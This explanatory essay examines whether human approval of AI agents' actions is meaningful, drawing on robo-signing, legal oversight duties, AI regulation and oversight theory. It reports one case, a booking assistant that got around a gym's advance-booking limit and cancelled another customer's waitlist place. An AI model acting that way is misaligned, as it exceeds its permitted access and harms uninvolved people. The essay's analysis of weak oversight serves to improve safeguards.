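In about half of American states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home. The lender usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims to know the facts personally. When millions of borrowers fell behind after 2007, the companies that collect mortgage payments had a few employees sign these affidavits in bulk. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* traces concern about the practice to testimony that several of these employees gave in the summer of 2010.

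Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to ProPublica, he also testified that neither he nor his team had verified what the affidavits said. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase said in the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* that its managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. She said she didn't know the facts herself but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

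Even at 10,000 documents a month, Stephan had nearly a minute for each, over five times as long as the three finance managers have for each action. But a manager who clicks an approval button may only be giving permission, not certifying something as Stephan did when he signed an affidavit. Stephan's affidavits were false even when the sums in them were right, and this matters because a court accepts an affidavit in place of a witness. The banks may be right that most of the borrowers had stopped paying, but that doesn't make the affair just a paperwork problem, as they described it.

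Stephan testified in December 2009 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, according to the legal scholars Liddell and Liddell. Ally did not halt evictions in 23 states until September 2010, after homeowners' lawyers had publicised his later testimony. The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that other companies, including the mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, might also be affected because they used Ally to service their loans. Stephan's name on the affidavits did not prevent the practice, but it helped to expose it because it gave lawyers somebody to question under oath.

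In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally and Chase, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of that was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed. People who had lost their homes received about $1,500 each.

Very few people went to prison over robo-signing, and none of them was a senior executive at the five banks. The best-known is Lorraine Brown, who ran DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders. Brown had staff sign other people's names on more than a million documents, and a federal judge sentenced her to five years in 2013. DocX's parent company paid $35 million to avoid prosecution. Brown was not a moral crumple zone, because she had organised the false signing herself. Forgery is also much easier to prove than carelessness. Stephan had signed his own name, so a prosecutor would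 have had to show what he believed about thousands of files he hadn't read.

### Four seconds on a lawsuit

The law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock in New Jersey for about $8,000 he owed on a credit card. Bock sued the firm in return, arguing that no lawyer had properly reviewed the case against him. Federal judge Kevin McNulty's ruling, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), describes a process much like the approval of AI agents' work.

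A debt buyer sent Pressler the basic facts electronically. Software checked that the debtor wasn't dead or bankrupt, non-lawyer staff checked the address and the time limit for suing, and a team filled in a standard complaint. The complaint then joined a queue for one lawyer, Ralph Gulko, who viewed it on one screen and a summary with any warning flags on another. If everything matched, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his signature. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day. On 20 October 2011 he reviewed 673, approved 663 and spent four seconds on Bock's.

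An eight-hour day would have given Gulko 43 seconds for each of the 673, so the volume of work doesn't fully explain why he spent only four. The firm had designed his job as a last look at the flags, and nobody there had read Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement that transferred the debt. He couldn't have learned what those documents said by looking longer at the same two screens.

American courts require "meaningful involvement" by a lawyer in debt collection letters and lawsuits that carry a lawyer's signature, because the signature implies that a lawyer has considered the case and thinks it sound. If no lawyer has, the signature misleads the debtor even if the debt is real. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency had sent about a million letters a year with a printed copy of its lawyer's signature, and the lawyer personally had to pay one recipient $1,000.

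McNulty extended this reasoning from letters to lawsuits. Under his test, a signed complaint is false and misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable enough inquiry to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it. He concluded that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it", though he did not object to the firm's automation and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review is enough.

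Pressler appealed, but the appeal court never decided whether four seconds was enough. The Supreme Court had just ruled in another case that people can't sue in federal court over a breach of the law that did them no concrete harm. The appeal judges therefore set the judgment aside and sent the case back (Rendell, 2016, in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*). McNulty (2017, in the same case) held that a misleading lawsuit was enough harm and restored the judgment.

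The firm, not Gulko, owed the $1,000 judgment, the most the statute allows for one person without proof of loss. That is a weak incentive for a firm that files hundreds of lawsuits a day against people who rarely hire lawyers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had more effect on the people in charge. In April 2016, it ordered Pressler and two of its partners to pay $1 million over the firm's mass lawsuits and required the firm to review evidence of the debts before suing.

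The same test may not apply to the three finance managers. Court rules define what a lawyer's signature means, but a click in a company's payment software has no set meaning unless a law, contract or policy gives it one. A company could adopt McNulty's test as its own policy, but managers with 10.8 seconds per action would break it thousands of times a day.

### Certifying a system instead of each entry

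A chief executive can't check every entry in a large company's accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read it, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, and state that they have recently evaluated those controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face ten years in prison, or twenty for doing so wilfully.

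This kind of signature is a better model for supervising AI agents than an affidavit because it comes with a duty to evaluate the controls. A finance director could truthfully certify that the company had tested its approval process and found that it stops 5% of harmful actions, but not that all of a day's 6,000 actions were sound.

Because executives certify reports only "as far as they know", however, they can defend themselves by denying that they knew of a fraud. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion for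 shareholders' losses.

Executives have responded to the Act by asking their subordinates to sign certificates too, and those subordinates often ask their own to do the same. This can bring bad news to executives if people lower down know the facts and feel free to report them. It can also produce a chain of people who each know only that somebody else has signed, as at Chase.

Under another part of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief may have to return a year's bonuses and their profits from selling its shares, regardless of what they knew. Courts have applied this even to executives who weren't accused of any wrongdoing. A similar rule for AI agents would require the finance director to return their bonus after a large loss, and no one would have to prove what the director knew about the managers' workload.

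### Directors who never asked

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to monitor the company. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, Judge William Allen held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. They breach this duty if they make no attempt, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its reports. Honest but poor oversight isn't a breach, and Allen called a claim that directors failed to monitor "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

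Shareholders rarely got far with this kind of claim until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received several positive tests for listeria, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the results. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

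Two years later, another Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against the directors of Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had never asked management for regular reports on it. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. The money went to Boeing because shareholders in these cases sue on the company's behalf, so the bereaved families had to bring their own claims.

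The gaps in the minutes hurt both boards. The company with three finance managers faces a different danger, because its log of 6,000 approvals makes it look as though somebody is checking everything. A board that wants protection from lawsuits could likewise create a safety committee, record its monthly meetings, and learn very little.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware judge Travis Laster held that officers, the senior managers who run a company, have the same duty within their own areas. David Fairhurst, who ran human resources, had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and taken part in it himself. Laster thought officers were often better placed than directors to spot such signs, and said they must report them upwards. He later dismissed the claims against the directors, which also ended the case against Fairhurst because it left the board to decide whether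 to sue him.

A finance director is an officer, so the McDonald's ruling would cover one at a Delaware company, but it probably wouldn't cover the three approvers. The ruling would matter more if the agents were breaking the law or endangering people than if they were wasting money, since Delaware judges are reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

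Britain puts a more demanding duty on senior managers in finance. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. Two people can share an area, but their statements should show who does what, which guards against the kind of confusion that arose between the two radar controllers in the Black Hawk shootdown. Parliament originally planned to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they hadn't.

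In April 2018, TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems from its former owner's computers to a new platform. The data arrived intact, but branch technology and online, mobile and telephone banking failed. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

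Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the move and for the bank's dealings with SABIS, a sister company. SABIS built the new platform and was to run it, relying on its own suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how assurances passed up this chain.

1. The suppliers told SABIS that they were ready or expected to be, with caveats.
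2. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident in the platform, though some tests were unfinished.
3. Abarca attested that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on its letter. He covered this in one paragraph and didn't attach the letter.
4. The board received a recommendation to go ahead, without the letter in its papers.

The regulator found that parts of the letter stated good intentions rather than reporting finished work. Abarca hadn't verified whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. He also didn't have TSB formally reassess SABIS after problems with the services that had moved early. Like Robodebt's Cabinet ministers, the board received papers that left out what it most needed to see.

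The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Abarca £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. It fined him because his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job and contributed to the disruption, not simply because the move had failed. Unlike a finance manager with ten seconds per payment, Abarca also had real authority, which makes the fine easier to defend. He had been instrumental in postponing the move the previous autumn, and could have demanded better evidence from SABIS.

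Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) records that TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines to its two regulators. That is about 600 times as much as Abarca paid. The law firm Macfarlanes pointed out that the finding against him concerned his own assurances to the board and left open how far senior managers might answer for misconduct by people under them. The firm expected more fines because 47 investigations into senior managers had been open in April 2022.

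A finance director who oversees AI agents could face different outcomes under the American and British duties. The table assumes a large loss at a Delaware company or a British bank. Its outcomes are estimates because it is not established how either set of rules applies to approvals of AI agents' actions.

| What the director had done before the loss | Delaware duty of oversight | Senior Managers Regime |
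|---|---|---|
| Never tried to find out how many harmful actions got through | Liable only if this amounted to bad faith | Probably in breach |
| Ignored a written warning that the managers could check only 360 actions a day | Possibly liable, especially if the agents were breaking the law | Probably in breach |
| Measured the catch rate and hired more managers when it was low | Not liable | Probably not in breach, despite the loss |

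### What British regulators said about AI in 2026

Early in 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that Britain's financial regulators weren't doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on an AI system. In its summary of the report, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that regulators saw no need for a dedicated senior role for AI. Responsibility for an agent therefore falls to whichever senior manager runs the business that uses it.

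In July 2026, the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, in which Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, expects firms and customers to delegate more financial decisions to AI. The Senior Managers Regime would stay as it was, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Mills recognised, however, that the regime would come under increasing pressure as AI systems start to act on firms' behalf (Freshfields, 2026).

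The promised guidance appeared on 19 October as a set of examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability as one of its three main subjects and advises firms to prepare evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)).

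The FCA addressed AI agents in November, saying that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules whether they built the AI system or bought it. A senior manager at a bank therefore can't avoid responsibility for a bad payment by blaming the agent's developer. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should be able to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and what controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

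This leaves open how well a senior manager has to understand the agent. The law firm HCR Law had asked earlier in the year whether a general grasp of a tool and its features is enough. A director could meet that standard by attending a presentation, but hardly anyone could meet one that required a detailed understanding of the model, since even developers can't fully explain what their models do. The TSB case suggests a standard in between, because the regulator expected Abarca to question evidence that other people gave him but not to understand every line of code. On that reading, a finance director could rely on agents without knowing how they work, but would have to test how many harmful actions they take and how many of those the managers stop.

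Pressure on firms could grow even though the rules stay the same. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings in AI use that it detected at more than 200 companies. Meanwhile, the government is trimming the regime. A bill that was before Parliament in July would remove its more prescriptive requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The UK government promises in its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* to keep strong standards of accountability.

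### Does a named signatory take more care?

Auditing offers some of the best evidence, because two countries began requiring audit reports to name an individual at known dates. When an audit firm examines a company's accounts, one of its partners directs the work. British audit reports used to carry only the firm's name, but for financial years beginning in or after April 2008, that partner has also had to sign personally.

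In a 2013 study, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared British audits from before and after partners began to sign them. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they used indirect signs of it. Abnormal accruals fell after the change. These are the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates and looks unusual for its circumstances, which can mean that managers are making the results look better than they are. Fewer companies narrowly met profit targets, and auditors qualified their approval of the accounts more often. Audit fees also rose, possibly because partners were doing more work, charging for the extra personal risk, or both.

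Since 2017, audit firms in the United States have had to name the partner who led each audit on a form filed with their regulator. A 2019 study by Lauren Cunningham and colleagues used several comparison groups of audits and found no clear change in audit quality or fees after the requirement took effect.

British partners sign the report that shareholders read, while American partners have their names entered in a database that investors must search. The American regulator had considered requiring a signature but decided to require only the name. The American rule would miss any extra care that the act of signing produces, though the evidence for such an effect is shaky. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. Later experiments failed to repeat the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021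 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

American partners may also have had less room to improve. They already faced inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits from shareholders than British partners did, and the companies they audited already knew their names. The financial crisis also began to hit British companies just as partners started to sign. Companies in trouble write down their assets and give auditors more reason to qualify their approval, so the British figures could have changed without the signatures. Carcello and Li also compared British companies with foreign ones, but the crisis affected countries differently. The American study covered a quieter period and is more convincing about what it measured, the effect of publishing a partner's name.

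Neither study gives much reason to expect that personal accountability would help with the three finance managers. Their names are already in the log, so naming them would add nothing. An audit partner who is worried about signing can assign more staff, demand documents and raise the fee. The managers can't do any of that, and a partner who had only 10.8 seconds for each set of accounts probably wouldn't have improved either.

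The evidence on senior managers is more favourable but weaker. When the PRA evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving people's behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, but their answers are still plausible, because a senior manager who fears a fine can change the budget, the staffing and the reports that reach the board.

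### When the company pays without a guilty individual

A person harmed by a company's AI agent may not need to identify anyone who did wrong. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept claims after travel, according to another page of its website, and it refused to pay.

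In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. He didn't have to identify an employee who had written or approved the answer, and quite possibly there was none. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, since a company that benefits from having software talk to its customers can't reasonably disclaim responsibility for what the software tells them.

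Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a binding contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. If an agent orders parts from a supplier, the company normally can't escape the contract by arguing that nobody checked the order. A manager's approval may be useful inside the company, but the supplier doesn't need it to enforce the contract.

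California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable, and a company can still argue that its agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. If the company with three finance managers were in California, it couldn't defend itself against a supplier's claim by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. Its approval log might support that argument, unless the managers had approved actions too quickly to review them properly.

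Courts are also considering whether the software's maker should be liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and alleges that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin in California let the case against Workday proceed. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf, if they had handed part of the hiring decision to its software. She saw no reason to treat software that rejects applicants differently from a person who does. In 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

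Holding the company liable gets victims compensated without a long argument about which of many people was at fault. The prospect of claims also gives the company a reason to hire more approvers, whether or not a company can be a moral agent.

The threat of having to pay compensation affects a company's behaviour more when more victims claim. Suppose each of the 12 harmful actions a day costs somebody outside the company £200, a total of £528,000 over 220 working days. If everyone claimed, the company would have good reason to spend a few hundred thousand pounds on preventing these losses. But if only 5% claimed, the share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal, it would pay £26,400 a year. A fourth finance manager, at £60 an hour for six hours a day, would cost £79,200, so a company that considered only its legal costs would not hire one.

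Compensation can also come too late to influence the people who made the decisions. By the time the first claim arrives, the finance director may have collected a bonus for the savings and moved to another employer. Insurance may also cover part of the cost. A settlement may let the company avoid explaining what happened, and some victims care more about that explanation than about the money.

Some harmful actions give nobody outside the company a reason to sue. If an agent pays a supplier's bill twice, for example, the company itself bears the loss. Only the directors or shareholders can then ask the finance director why nobody noticed, and they first have to find out about the double payment.

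## Meaningful approval

Fines, lawsuits and lost bonuses give a company a reason to improve its approvals, but they don't establish what makes an approval good. Philosophers have tried to answer that question for weapons that select their own targets, and lawmakers for automated decisions about jobs, loans and benefits. Their answers overlap a good deal, and most also apply to managers who approve AI agents' actions.

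### Control over the whole system

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) noted in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policymakers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and proposed one. They argued that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person's whole job may be to push a button when a light comes on.

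Their theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons for wanting it to act or hold back. To test this, one asks what the system would have done if the facts had been different. In one of their examples, software that seemed to have learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies perfectly was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would therefore have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

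The system behind an approved payment includes the manager and the approval screen as well as the agent. Even when the payment goes to a genuine supplier, the system meets the tracking condition only if it would have stopped the payment had the account belonged to a fraudster. A system whose approvers catch 5% of harmful actions usually wouldn't have stopped it. Software that blocked unverified accounts would meet the condition even if the manager missed the fraud, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to respond to the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's.

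The tracing condition extends the idea of tracing a drunk driver's responsibility back to the decision to drink. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The programmers meet the first requirement and the commanders meet the second, but the condition fails because no one person meets both.

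The same split could easily arise in the invented company. The engineers know the approval screen doesn't show when a supplier's bank account changed, but they assume payments are the responsibility of the managers, who accept this but assume the screen shows everything important. A single conversation could fix this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and designers should make such a check possible. A manager about to take over the approvals could ask to see how a few known frauds look on the screen.

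Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has full control of it and is culpable for that reason. A company could also meet the tracing condition through one well-informed finance director, even if its three managers approve whatever they are sent. Judging the managers' approvals therefore requires conditions that apply to the managers themselves.

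### What an approver needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. It argues that a person can reliably reduce risk only with causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The table applies these four conditions to a finance manager.

| Condition | What the manager needs | How it can fail |
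|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A refusal that stops the action | The agent sends the request again and a colleague approves it |
| Access to knowledge | Enough facts about this action to recognise a risk and know what to do about it | The screen hides a change of bank account |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide freely and act on the decision | The work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
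| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent harm, weighed fairly against other people's interests | The manager earns a bonus for speed |

Sterz and colleagues distinguish a real but unattractive option from a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. A manager who can refuse a payment but expects an argument about it still has causal power. The manager also needs enough knowledge for the job, though not complete knowledge. Time isn't a separate condition, because a shortage of it weakens the others. A rushed manager knows less, and in extreme cases may lose the power to act before it is too late.

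Approval of an agent's actions is meaningful if the approver has the knowledge, power, time and motive to refuse when refusal is right. Time deserves separate mention because the company directly controls how much of it the approver has.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for how they handle the risk, and anyone who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. If they are right, a manager who is unable to check payments can't be morally responsible for the bad ones. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment which suggests that people in this position sense it. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with its crash than participants who had a choice.

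The formula wrongly excuses people who caused their own incapacity, such as the night guard who fell asleep on shift or a manager who proposed the 2,000-a-day workload. Sterz and colleagues describe what a person needs at the moment of decision, so an inquiry also has to look at that person's earlier choices.

Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague in the theory, since a factory robot may need a stop button while software that ranks university applicants may only need someone who can disregard its ranking. That is reasonable for a theory, but a court or regulator has to decide whether a particular person did enough.

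### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are "based solely on automated processing". Companies can avoid the restriction by involving a human, but the involvement has to be real. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation paper, quotes official EU guidelines under which a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", but adds that nobody has fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes a partial definition from the same guidelines, which require someone with "authority and competence to change the decision" who considers all the relevant data. An Amsterdam court found that Uber's two signatures didn't meet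 this kind of standard.

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* distinguishes decisions by whether there was "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers may do so by regulation. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026, according to the amended statute, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Token review now has milder consequences than before, because most decisions without meaningful human involvement are lawful if the company provides safeguards. The company must inform the people affected and let them object, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

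The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Three managers who click through 6,000 requests would pass this test because they could have rejected any of them. They would probably fail the ordinary British test. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers need active and genuine involvement by someone who can change the outcome before it takes effect. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

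California's privacy regulations, completed in 2025, are more specific. They count a human as involved only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions come close to requiring knowledge and causal power, and they also require the person to have done the review.

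Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly governs how companies design "high-risk" systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

| Rule | What it requires of the human | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data | Since 2018 |
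| British Act, general test | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Fully since 5 February 2026 |
| British Act, intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | A separate test for these services |
| California's regulations | Ability to interpret the output, actual review, and authority to change the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Ability to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

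*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the two dates for Article 14 apply to different types of system and reflect a delay that the EU approved in June 2026. It adds that AI agents aren't necessarily high-risk under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's classification depends on its task. Agents that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but an agent that processes invoices normally isn't. The data protection rules cover only significant decisions about individuals. The three finance managers could therefore approve a full day of payments to corporate suppliers without most of these tests applying.

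The rules barely address an overseer's motives. Sterz and colleagues found that an overseer's "fitting intentions" have little direct equivalent in Article 14, which concerns what overseers are able to do. A company could give a manager training, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and still pay the manager by the number of requests answered.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink criticises Article 14 of the EU AI Act because it can turn the overseer into a liability sponge. Telling a manager about automation bias doesn't cure it, but it makes it harder for the manager to plead ignorance, while the system's maker and the employer can both show that they provided what the Act requires. However, the Act places its duties on those companies, not on the individual overseer, so the overseer is more likely to face blame, or liability under other laws, than a fine under the Act itself.

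Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary but deals with agents directly. It advises companies to set limits on what an agent can do before deploying it, and to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is working. Otherwise, a company could follow the wording of every test in the table without learning whether its approvers catch anything.

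### An expert, a summary and a bonus

An experienced accountant has ten seconds to review each payment. She knows how invoice fraud works, has the authority to refuse and wants to do the job well. But the condition requires knowledge of the particular payment, which her general expertise doesn't give her. Ten seconds may be enough if the fraud is visible on the screen. Sterz and colleagues accept that someone who instantly hits a stop button to save a worker has made a real decision. But if she could discover the fraud only by opening two documents and phoning the supplier, her approval isn't meaningful, even with more training.

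Another manager has an hour for each payment but sees only the agent's own summary, which says that the bank account belongs to the supplier. If the summary is correct, the manager's belief is true, and accurate past summaries may give a good reason for it. But the manager would have believed the same thing if the agent had been fooled. The belief fails the tracking test in the same way as the software that looked for snow. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this problem substitution, meaning that the system that acted also supplies the explanation and the checks that justify the action. The manager needs at least one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the bank's own record of the account holder.

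Such evidence may be scarce. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents for signs of various controls. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37, independent checking in four, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in one. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't describe in public. Still, a buyer who relied on these documents would learn much more about how an agent's actions are recorded than about how anyone would judge them.

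A third manager has the evidence, the time and the right to refuse, but earns 10p for each request answered. A proper check takes three minutes, during which the manager could approve more than 16 requests at the usual pace, so each check costs the manager about £1.60 in lost bonus. The manager earns nothing extra for stopping a £40,000 fraud. Because the manager can still refuse, they are morally responsible for careless approvals under the formula. The company is also responsible, because it chose to pay for speed.

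Small obstacles can have the same effect as a bonus. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let bad outputs through to avoid filing one. On many approval screens, a refusal needs a written reason while an approval needs one click. A company could even out the effort by asking for a short reason in both cases when the stakes are high. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes that designers can't prevent conflicts of interest but can encourage the right intentions by making the work satisfying. More satisfying work may help with boredom, but it is unlikely to outweigh a bonus.

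### The gym's waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the assistant ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model operate websites, calendars and other services. The assistant got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked if it could also move him up a waiting list.

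The gym's booking software didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the one who had made it. The agent tried cancelling the first person's place on the list, and it worked. Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to put the other customer back, and it replied that it couldn't. The story depends largely on Andrew's account, which some readers doubted because he works for a company that sells AI products. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

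ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, responded by recommending that people review and approve their agents' actions. In *Approval is not oversight* (2026), Unless, a company that sells its own customer-service agent, argues that a permission request would have achieved nothing in this case because the harmful step looked exactly like what Andrew wanted.

Which of them is right depends on how the request is worded. Andrew would surely have approved "Move you up the waiting list?", since he had just asked for that. He might also have approved a line of code that cancelled reservation number 48213. But he might well have refused "Remove another customer from the list? This may be impossible to undo", because he tried to reverse the cancellation when he learned of it. To write that request, the agent or the software around it would have had to detect that the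 place belonged to somebody else. The request would also have had to come before the agent's "test", because the test itself cancelled the reservation.

Even a clear request might not have protected the other customer, because Andrew stood to gain from the cancellation. A keener gym-goer could have understood the request and approved it. His approval would have made him responsible without making the cancellation fair to the stranger, who had no say in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should respond to, and here the answer has to include the other customers and the gym. A finance manager has a similar conflict of interest when an agent proposes to pay small suppliers late so that the company's cash balance looks better. An approver who benefits from the action is a poor safeguard, so the affected party needs separate protection. The gym could have provided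 it by letting customers cancel only their own bookings.

### Testing approvers with planted errors

A company can check most of the conditions by experiment. To test causal power, it can have a manager refuse a harmless trial payment and track what happens. If the agent resubmits the payment under a new number and another manager approves it, the refusal was a pseudo-option.

Knowledge and attention are harder to observe, but airports can test both. Their X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The screener flags the bag or lets it pass, and the machine then indicates that the threat was fake. Over time, the airport learns what share of these images each screener finds.

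The invented company could do the same with false payments that its software would never carry out. At five a day, each manager would see 100 in twenty working days. A manager who refused 14 of them would have an estimated catch rate of 14%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. At the managers' usual pace, reviewing the five would take less than a minute a day.

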